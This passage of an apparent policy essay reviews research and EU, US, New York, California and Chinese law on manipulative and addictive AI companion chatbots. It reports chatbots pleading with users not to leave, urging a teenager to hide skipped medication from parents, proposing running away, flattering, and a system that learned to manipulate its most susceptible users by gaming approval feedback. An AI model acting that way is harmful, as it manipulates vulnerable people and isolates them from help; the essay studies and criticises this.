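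*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested warmth more directly. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it either seek a relationship with the user or avoid one, and randomly assigned people to different versions for a month. The relationship-seeking model made people feel 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but the effect faded with repeated use. After a month, it made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People's attachment persisted even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

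This is the strongest evidence here on the effects of making a chatbot warmer. It is evidence against the claims that a more affectionate chatbot will make people healthier and that a month with one will make most people ill. However, it compares two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either was better or worse than no chatbot.

Companion chatbots are not necessarily habit-forming for people who didn't seek them out. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The review reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who install Replika because they are lonely may well respond differently from people whom researchers assigned to a chatbot.

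The longest study followed people who had chosen a companion for themselves, but it was a survey, not a trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) questioned 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained chatbot companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to account for the link. The result held when the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. But nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that. Losing touch with friends could also cause both the lower well-being and the continued use.

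The same person can benefit from a chatbot and become dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness and more problematic use. Averages could hide this group, because a loneliness questionnaire would record only the benefit.

### Teenagers and people in distress

Teenagers are likely to respond differently because they have had less practice at ending conversations, have fewer relationships to compare this one with, and depend on adults whose rules a companion can undermine. Hiniker and colleagues report that when a user worried about a nine o'clock curfew, a romantic companion suggested a few more minutes. Another companion complained that parents spoil the fun and proposed running away.

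These examples show what a chatbot can write to a young person, but not how often it does so or what happens next. The experiments on goodbyes and the ChatGPT trial enrolled adults, whose average age was about 40, so their results do not measure harm to children. De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents among the groups that researchers still need to study. The argument for extra protection therefore rests mainly on what psychologists know about adolescents in general and on individual cases, some of them now in court. That may be enough to justify caution.

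There is a little more evidence about vulnerable adults. In the ChatGPT trial, people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. These findings were exploratory, and researchers cannot randomly assign people's attachment tendencies. The findings suggest which users to monitor, but they do not show that the chatbot harmed them.

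A conversation that relieves someone's distress can also delay their treatment. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults in romantic relationships with AI. One man saw a therapist twice a week and used the companion app Kindroid when he had a meltdown between sessions. A woman said her companion made her more stable and helped her keep taking her medication. Another man stopped his medication and therapy after his companion helped him manage stress by other means. He thought this was good for him, and he would have counted as a success in a satisfaction survey, but only a clinician who followed him for some time could tell whether he was right.

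Some chatbot replies are dangerous. Hiniker and colleagues report that when a user told Character.AI she disliked the medication she took for a mental health disorder, the chatbot suggested hiding the pill at breakfast and pretending to her parents that she had taken it. In another case, a user confided to ChatGPT that they had lied to avoid being sent to a psychiatric hospital, and ChatGPT promised to listen without judging. That may have been the kindest thing anyone had offered the user, but it also presented the chatbot as safer than the people who could have arranged treatment.

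Distress may also come from the relationship itself. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Another was hurt when her AI companion seemed to become less invested in their relationship. The study found that sadness and dependence often occurred together when people shared their private lives. It doesn't establish whether the companion deepened the sadness or was merely present when people felt it.

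### Could a companion be warm without being clingy?

Defenders of companion chatbots reply that the support works because of warmth and memory. Few people would confide in a chatbot that answered impersonally, and it would be distressing to have to explain a bereavement from the beginning every evening. Even Hiniker and colleagues accept that a therapy chatbot may work better if the user feels an emotional connection to it. They would allow attachment only when it serves a specific goal that benefits the user, not as a goal in itself.

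The comfort and the dependence partly have the same cause. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), users tell a companion more because it seems non-judgemental and responds positively, and these disclosures strengthen both the relationship and their reliance on it. A designer can't remove the reliance without also affecting the relationship. But the trials give no reason to think more warmth is always better, since a relationship-seeking model improved people's mood only briefly.

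Pleas for the user to stay at the end of a conversation are the easiest feature to remove. By then the user has already had any comfort the conversation offered. People who received the "one more thing" reply stayed longer than those who received a neutral goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more. Flourish already operates without such replies. Companies could also remove false promises of secrecy, criticism of the user's family and friends, and arguments that end at a paywall, since users can feel heard without them. They could stop companions from claiming to suffer when the user is away, although some users enjoy caring for a character and might reasonably want to switch this behaviour on.

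Prompts to continue need more care. A chatbot needs to ask some questions, because they can help someone explain what is wrong, but a teaser that withholds part of an answer has no such use. Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks in the conversation, easy exits and summaries of how much time people spend. They also suggest a mode without social and emotional features, possibly as the default. Offering this mode as an option has little downside, but making it the default might deprive lonely people of something that helps them through a bad night. Existing trials are too short to show whether these people would be better off without those features in the long run.

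Memory is harder to judge, because none of these trials shows the effect of removing a companion's memory while keeping its warmth. Letting users see and delete what it remembers would preserve most of the benefit. It would also be sensible to bar companies from using those memories to sell upgrades or to find the plea that works best on a particular person. Hiniker and colleagues propose the more radical change of giving each user a team of chatbots, so that she doesn't become attached to any one. This might reduce dependence but could also remove her feeling that someone knows her.

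Companies would do least harm by removing a chatbot or feature before people become attached to it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user described the loss as the slow death of a two-year bond. People who had fallen in love with Replika reported similar grief after its maker changed how it behaved. Making a clingy companion chatbot more distant overnight may correct a real fault, but its most dependent users will experience the change as rejection. The company could warn them first, make the change gradually, and let them keep their old conversations.

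## Laws that prohibit manipulation

A company that profits when its chatbot pleads with users may not stop the pleading voluntarily. A legislature can prohibit manipulation in general terms and leave regulators and courts to decide which conduct breaches the standard. Traffic law includes specific rules, such as speed limits, but also the general offence of careless driving, which covers anything from reading a newspaper at the wheel to conduct that lawmakers did not foresee. The general rule leaves fewer gaps, but drivers can't always tell in advance what would breach it, and someone has to prove the breach afterwards.

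The European Union and the United States both have general standards that apply to manipulative software. The European rules are more specific about AI.

### The ban in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright. The first two bans, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation and have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine for violating either is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

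Under point (a), an authority has to establish three things:

- **Technique.** The AI system uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- **Distorted behaviour.** The technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
- **Significant harm.** The result causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

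Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The authority must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

Both points apply whether distorting behaviour was the objective or the effect, so an authority need not prove that anyone intended it. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the Commission interprets "purposefully" to include software that learned a manipulative technique by trial and error. A system can therefore be manipulative even if nobody planned it, for instance because it learned to game the human feedback used in its training. A company has a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

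The guidelines distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation mainly by whether it is open and respects people's autonomy. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with other laws.

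The Commission also describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It reasons that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, because any discomfort from quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The ban can therefore allow hidden influence that does people good, even though philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence would still call it manipulation.

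The guidelines bind neither courts nor national authorities, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

### A walking coach and a guilty goodbye

The table shows how point (a) applies to three examples from earlier sections: the coach that counts steps, the version of that coach that counts minutes and holds back colleagues' friendly messages until the office worker feels left out, and a companion chatbot that tells a user who has just said goodbye that it needs them.

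| Element | Coach that counts steps | Coach that counts minutes | Companion's plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably not, if the app is open about its purpose | Yes, it creates a false impression that her colleagues are ignoring her | Arguably, because it presents a machine as needy |
| Distorted behaviour | Hard to show, since she can ignore a suggestion | Likely, if she opens the app only because she feels left out | Likely, since she had already decided to leave |
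| Significant harm | No | Only if she becomes seriously anxious or loses a great deal of time | Not from one goodbye |

The harm requirement excludes most everyday manipulation. In the farewell experiment described in the previous section, a plea to stay kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply. At that rate, a plea every night would take up about 2.6 hours of a user's time a year, an annoyance that few judges would call significant harm.

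Under the preamble to the Act, harm can build up over time, and the guidelines consider the vulnerability of the people affected. A companion's plea to stay could therefore be unlawful if it kept a suicidal user talking instead of calling for help. The Commission gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues create an addiction-like attachment and may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

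Point (b) would do little for the office worker, because her fear since her father's stroke does not fall under age, disability, or social or economic situation. The guidelines also exclude loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, though a system that exploits it might still breach point (a). The nurse in Lachman's example, who told her employer's AI about the cost of her divorce, has a better claim, since the Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as heavy debt can count.

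No authority appears to have published a decision under either provision, so it is unclear how much harm is enough to breach them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that chatbots have few obligations under the AI Act unless they are explicitly manipulative. A companion chatbot that is only somewhat manipulative could therefore escape most of the Act.

### Deceptive design on platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has applied to most platforms since February 2024, and it applies whether or not the design causes harm. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act. It found, among other things, that X's blue checkmark deceived users,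 because it looked like a sign that X had verified an account when anyone could buy one.

The article has two large gaps, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the EU's older consumer law or its data protection law already covers. To count as a platform, a service has to spread its users' material to the public. Instagram does this, but a walking coach that sends private messages to one person does not, and a companion chatbot probably doesn't either. The law also exempts small companies.

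The second gap means that Article 25 rarely applies when a company is selling something, because a consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, covers most commercial tricks. National authorities have used the directive successfully against dark patterns, but have usually had to argue each case from broad principles. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already but hasn't stopped it from spreading. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups.

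### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2005 directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate and adopt it. It would apply twelve months after entering into force.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) covers unfair commercial practices, online and offline, by any trader who targets consumers in the EU. It keeps the substance of the old Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, including the general ban on unfair practices and the rules against misleading and aggressive selling. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states, which now each have their own version of the directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think it should be called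 the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation because it would also apply to shops with no website.

The Commission also needs a regulation because it can enforce only rules that apply directly. At present, it can coordinate national consumer authorities but can't enforce these rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A companion proposal would let it investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

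#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would also cover interfaces likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour in some other way. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the maker of a walking coach.

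The proposal would make manipulation easier to prove than it is under the AI Act. The authority would only need to show that an interface is likely to manipulate people, and wouldn't have to prove significant harm. The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which consumer law protects. If a companion's plea keeps a user for another half minute, she has bought nothing and lost too little time to matter under the AI Act, but the company may still have interfered with a protected decision.

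The companion's maker could still argue that Article 10 concerns interfaces, and that a sentence a language model writes is content. This argument seems weak for a product whose interface is a conversation, but a court would have to settle it.

#### Ten banned tricks

The proposal adds a blacklist of dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would only have to show that a company used one. Two days before publication, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a draft containing ten. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists them:

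- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal
- wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative
- making false or unfounded claims about a product's availability or popularity
- repeating low-stock warnings during checkout
- preselecting options that add products or quantities
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made
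- confusing people with double negatives
- sending notifications that falsely imply that someone has contacted the user

According to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the published proposal also includes ten dark patterns in a list of 62 banned practices. The examples he and Domínguez de Olazábal give from the proposal match the draft, but the final wording of the others may differ.

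Most of these tricks come from online shops, but some have equivalents in the products discussed here. If the office worker turns down a paid plan and the coach raises it again every morning, the coach is pressing her to change her choice. An alert made to look like a message from a colleague would fall under the ban on false notifications. A companion that begs a user to stay might also count as pressing her to change a choice. The hint at "one more thing", which kept people longest in the farewell experiment, is harder to fit into any of the ten because it doesn't press anyone or state anything false, so an authority would have to use the general ban instead.

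The Commission could add to the blacklist without a new law, through a delegated act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over this, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban may be one. Sibony and colleagues would go further, letting the Commission update the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. The power seems justified as long as each addition is specific, because software can generate a new trick overnight, while Parliament and the Council would take years to add it to the list.

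#### Profiles and prices

Two articles would limit what traders may do with personal profiles. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. The coach's maker could not use the office worker's blood pressure to decide which advertisements she sees. Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling when they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

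Neither article requires traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also means a company can avoid liability by not checking. Its software could learn that people who open the app at three in the morning will pay more, and charge them more, without anyone at the company checking whether they are vulnerable.

In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. Under that article, a company could therefore lawfully time an advertisement for an evening when it infers that an adult user is lonely from how often they open the app. The advertisement could still breach the general ban on unfair practices.

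#### Who counts as vulnerable

Under consumer law, authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer. If the practice targets particularly vulnerable people, they can judge it by its effect on those people instead, so a message that wouldn't fool most adults may still be unfair. The 2005 directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as causes of vulnerability. The proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

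Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough to qualify for protection. She argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies observe these states and adapt to them. Both have a point. The office worker would probably qualify in the week of her father's stroke, which the old wording didn't clearly cover. She probably wouldn't qualify on an ordinary evening when she was tired and easier to persuade, although a learning system is most likely to find such moments because they happen so often.

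Other reformers wanted to change the general standard. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends that the law treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" as a breach of a trader's duty of care. The asymmetry is that a company knows a lot about its users and controls what they see, while they know little about the company. Under this rule, the coach's maker would be at fault for using what it knew about her against her interests, even if her distress was mild. The Commission instead kept the substance of the old general clause.

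#### Agents that buy things

The proposal also has rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš reports that a company offering such an agent would have to let each user choose one of three settings before first use. The agent could ask her to confirm every contract, ask only about certain ones, such as those above a price she sets, or make contracts without asking. She could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to tell her the price and who the seller is.

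A walking coach with access to the office worker's bank card could then buy her new shoes only within limits she had set. The rules would also require companies to disclose information, with the aim of preventing what the legal scholar Christoph Busch calls "double agents", which work for the seller as well as the buyer. Disclosure may not be enough, because in the book-buying experiment described earlier, labelling books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the chatbot's success in steering people towards them.

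*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further proposed rules on subscriptions. A free trial could not become a paid plan unless users actively accepted, and they could cancel online in a few clicks. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 per person in the EU. A separate section of the proposal addresses addictive features, mostly by requiring an off switch.

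### Unfairness and deception in American law

The United States has no federal law specifically against AI manipulation. Authorities rely on consumer protection laws, mainly Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and every state has a similar law.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The coach's message that everyone else in the group has reached the target is true, but it may still be deceptive because the group has only two members. A companion's claim to be lonely is harder to challenge as deceptive, because nearly all users know they are talking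 to a machine. To show that the claim is unfair, an authority would need to prove substantial injury, and the company would argue that users could have avoided it by closing the app.

These laws can apply to a product's design. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC also relied on a specific law about online subscriptions. Its complaint cited internal material, including Amazon's name for the cancellation process, "Iliad", after Homer's long poem.

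State attorneys general are now using consumer law against AI companies. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Florida has sued separately. Their claims are allegations that they must prove in court.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, including the Young People's Alliance, asked the FTC to investigate the companion app Replika. They alleged that its maker misled potential users about the app's benefits and designed it to make people emotionally dependent. Such a complaint does not oblige the FTC to act. The first allegation would be easier to prove, because investigators can compare an advertisement with the research it cites. To prove the second, they would need to know how the company chose the companion's behaviour and how that behaviour affected users.

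A company's own promises can also be used against it. Suppose the walking coach's maker advertises that it doesn't try to maximise time in the app, while its engineers have set time in the app as the reward. The FTC or a state could argue that the promise was false and that people chose the app because of it, without having to prove that any message manipulated anyone. A company could avoid this by making no such promises, so the approach works best against companies that want a reputation for caring about their users.

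AI companies can also argue that the constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this defence at an early stage of the case. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court did not make a final ruling on the question.

### How do you prove it?

General standards suit software that learns, because such software can find tactics that no legislator has listed. If a law banned guilt-inducing farewells, a system that maximises session length could switch to cliffhangers without anyone at the company noticing. A general ban on manipulation covers both tactics, as well as the timing of messages, which is hard to describe in a blacklist. However, authorities have to prove much more under a general standard, and personalisation makes this harder.

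Causation can be hard to prove even when the other facts are not in dispute. Under the AI Act, an authority must show that someone decided differently because of the technique, and one person's history will rarely show this. If a manipulative wording added 1.4 percentage points, the nudge units' average, to the office worker's one-in-six chance of taking a walk, detecting the effect reliably would take more than 11,000 messages with that wording and as many without it. At five a day, her coach would need over twelve years to send them. A company with 100,000 users could run the same comparison in a day, and may already have done so.

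Outsiders can't easily repeat such a test, because a journalist who signs up for the coach will get messages tailored to her. If a system manipulates only the 2 percent of users who are most susceptible, as the chatbot trained on simulated approval learned to do, an investigator who interviewed 50 users at random would have a 36 percent chance of meeting none of those manipulated. Any she did meet might not know they had been manipulated. Investigators can pose as vulnerable users, but a system with months of data on each person may treat a new account differently.

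The evidence can also disappear when the company retrains its model. A screenshot proves that the chatbot wrote a message, but not that it regularly writes such messages or that it produced those words because they influence that particular user.

Some of these problems call for different legal tests. The proposed Article 10 helps because it requires proof only that an interface is likely to manipulate people, and the blacklist requires no proof of effect. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, asks lawmakers in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to make fairness by design and by default part of every business's professional duty. BEUC also wants companies, which hold the evidence, to bear the burden of proving that they comply. But no company can prove that a language model will never write a manipulative sentence, so the law would have to specify what counts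 as adequate proof, such as passing certain tests.

Other problems can be solved only with access to data. EDRi (2026) proposes that regulators be able to examine data on what people were exposed to and what a system was optimising. Data on optimisation would distinguish the two walking coaches, which differ only in their objective. An inspector who could see the reward would quickly know whether the software optimises for steps or minutes of use, which a user might not discover even after long study of her notifications. The results of the company's own experiments would also help, because they show which messages it knew to be effective, and on whom.

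Existing laws can already require companies to disclose information about their products. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. X was fined partly for obstructing researchers. In the United States, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can demand this information without accusing a company of breaking the law.

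Audits also have weaknesses. A company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over how thoroughly the auditor investigates. Chat logs are among the most private records people create, and few users would want officials to read theirs, even for their own protection. Inspectors could avoid much of this intrusion by asking for experimental results and totals, or by having software classify conversations inside the company's systems, as Anthropic's researchers did in their study of disempowerment.

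Access requirements alone would also give companies a reason not to study their systems' effects. If the coach's maker never measures how its messages affect anxious users, it has no evidence of harm to hand over. EDRi therefore also wants companies to log their design decisions, run fairness tests and complete impact assessments for systems that influence people's decisions. The log would show when someone changed the reward from steps to minutes, and whether anyone had considered how that would affect users' walking.

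## Laws that restrict addictive and companion features

A legislature can avoid many of these problems of proof by naming a product feature, such as autoplay, and banning it, limiting it to adults or requiring a way to turn it off. An inspector can then check for the feature by opening the app, without having to know what the system optimises or whether anyone watched a video they would otherwise have skipped. But a company can comply with such a law and get the same result another way, for instance by replacing autoplay with a teaser for the next video.

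### An off switch for adults

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act uses this approach for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep all of these, but would generally have to let people turn them off. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft, adds notifications unrelated to the user's activity and AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people interacting. The Act as a whole would apply to online shops, streaming services, booking sites and games as well as social media, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

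If she wanted, the office worker could then switch off her streak counter and the alerts about colleagues who have overtaken her, and still get her lunchtime suggestion.

An off switch is harder to build for a chatbot's affectionate manner than for autoplay, because no single component of a language model produces that manner. The developer would need a second, more reserved mode and a way to check that the model stays in it. This seems feasible, since researchers have already altered a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Regulators would still have to decide how friendly a chatbot can be before it counts as simulating a relationship.

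Other parts of the proposal make Article 17 harder to evade. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's chapter on digital fairness, so a company that buried the switch deep in its menus could break the law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a breach of that chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to show that the missing switch affected anyone's decisions. Sibony and colleagues note that the Commission could also update Article 17, like the blacklist of dark patterns, by delegated act.

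The Commission considered a stronger rule that would have required companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this rule partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She finds this hard to accept, and points out that 58 percent of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it does not measure public opinion.

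BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) had also recommended the stronger rule, which would require businesses to switch off by default any feature that may cause addiction-like behaviour. Kitson's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026) reports that BEUC's Agustín Reyna still welcomed the weaker proposal as a "much-needed tool" for giving people control over their time and money.

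According to Domínguez de Olazábal, some of the features in Article 17 may already be unlawful under the Act's general ban on manipulative interfaces, and a company might argue that its off switch makes them lawful. The legislature could rule out that argument by adding a sentence stating that an off switch is no defence to manipulation.

### Separate rules for children

An off switch relies on users to judge their own interests and act on that judgement, which a twelve-year-old is less able to do. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate regulation for minors, the EU KIDS Act. Its plans include banning children under 13 from social media and making companies adapt their platforms for older children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive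 design" in their operative provisions.

The two proposals split their coverage roughly by age. The draft of the Digital Fairness Act gave adults the off switch, and the proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. But Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, expects considerable overlap, because both target many of the same design practices and the Digital Services Act already protects minors. Article 28 of that law requires platforms open to minors, except the smallest, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines on Article 28 are more than 60 pages long and recommend measures such as private accounts by default. A company whose app attracts both teenagers and adults could therefore have to comply with three laws for the same feed.

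Existing law may cover addictive design. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act through its endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) calls this the first enforcement action to focus on a platform's harmful architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition. The finding does not yet settle what the law requires, because TikTok can contest it.

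### New York's twelve banned features

A new New York law bans certain AI companion features for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, as bill S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes New York as the first American state to enact such a ban. An earlier New York law requires only that companions have a protocol for suicidal users and tell people that they are not talking to a human, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*.

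The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a covered AI companion as a generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The definition does not mention friendship or emotional support, so it covers ChatGPT, a homework tutor and a walking coach that can hold a conversation, as well as Replika.

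The ban exempts systems used for a business's internal purposes or employee productivity. It also exempts systems used for customer service, and those used for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, but in both cases only if the system can't respond on other topics.

The table lists the twelve kinds of unsafe feature, with an example of how an imaginary maths tutor for a 14-year-old might break the rule against each one.

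| What the system may not do with a minor | How a maths tutor might breach it |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a human, living or feeling character, real or fictional | It writes that his test score made it happy |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | It calls itself his teacher |
| Present outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals | It writes that it prefers his second proof |
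| Engage in flattery or sycophancy | It calls him a genius |
| Raise his emotions without a prompt | It asks whether he is feeling frustrated |
| Use health information or personal matters from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago | It recalls that he panics in exams |
| Deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Its cartoon face cries when he logs off |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies | Depends on future regulations |
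| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | It suggests skipping meals before an exam to stay sharp |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | It tells him to hide his difficulties from his parents |
| Put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails | It overrides its night-time limit to save his streak |
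| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Any such output |

If this tutor praises the pupil and remembers last week's lesson, it is a covered companion and doesn't clearly fit an exemption. Its maker could argue that tutoring is research assistance, but would then have to stop the tutor from answering anything outside maths.

The bill does not define flattery. "You factorised that correctly" is a fact about his work, while "you're a genius" is flattery. "Great effort" could be either, so a cautious company might remove it. That might affect his learning only slightly, since the feedback research described earlier found that praise added little to performance. But praise might still help keep a discouraged pupil from giving up.

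The tutor could probably remember that the student reached quadratic equations last week, because that is not health information and is hardly a personal matter. But if he mentioned that he is dyslexic or panics in exams, the tutor could not use this in the next session, even to give him larger print or a gentler first question. A good human teacher would remember such things. The same restriction also stops a companion from using a child's confessions to work out which plea will keep him talking, and the bill doesn't distinguish between these uses.

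The ban on implying a professional relationship is the most awkward rule for an AI tutor, because tutoring is a professional relationship. A company might have to present its product as a study tool and avoid anything that makes it sound like a teacher. The rule against human characters also covers fictional ones, so a history app probably could not let pupils interview a simulated Cleopatra.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, has made a similar criticism of the wording. She asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies that need an answer before January may find it easiest to bar minors from their products.

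#### Age checks and penalties

The law also affects adults. A company may provide the twelve features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor. Unless it checks everyone's age, it has to remove the features for everyone in the state. The office worker might have to prove she is an adult before her coach could remember her blood pressure from the day before.

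Until the state's detailed rules on age checks are in force, companies must use a reasonable method of their own. They may accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be older. They must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't require a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

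The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the bill does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each affected child once, a company with 10,000 minors among its users could face a penalty of $250 million. Counting each message would produce a far larger sum. A court can also order the company to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing a model could hurt an AI company more than the fine.

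### California and China

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and mostly requires notices and safety procedures. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs, a narrower group than New York's law covers. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas the attorney general enforces New York's law. The legislature removed an earlier provision that would have restricted unpredictable rewards.

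Governor Gavin Newsom signed stricter laws in September 2026. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that one requires chatbot developers to carry out and publish annual child safety risk assessments and submit their products to independent audits. Levy adds that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks. An auditor may therefore find a harmful feature that no legislator has listed, as long as the assessment covers the right risks. The other law bans social media platforms from using addictive features for users under 16.

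In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a consultation draft of rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The draft bars providers from designing these services to replace people's social contacts, control their psychology or cause addiction. It requires a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor uses emotional companionship services, and a human to take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide. Providers of companionship services must also make it easy to leave and end the interaction when a user asks. The final rules may differ from this draft.

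These approaches have different effects on the two farewell tactics from the experiments described earlier: a companion's plea that it needs the user, and a hint at "one more thing".

| Rule | "I need you" | "One more thing" |
|---|---|---|
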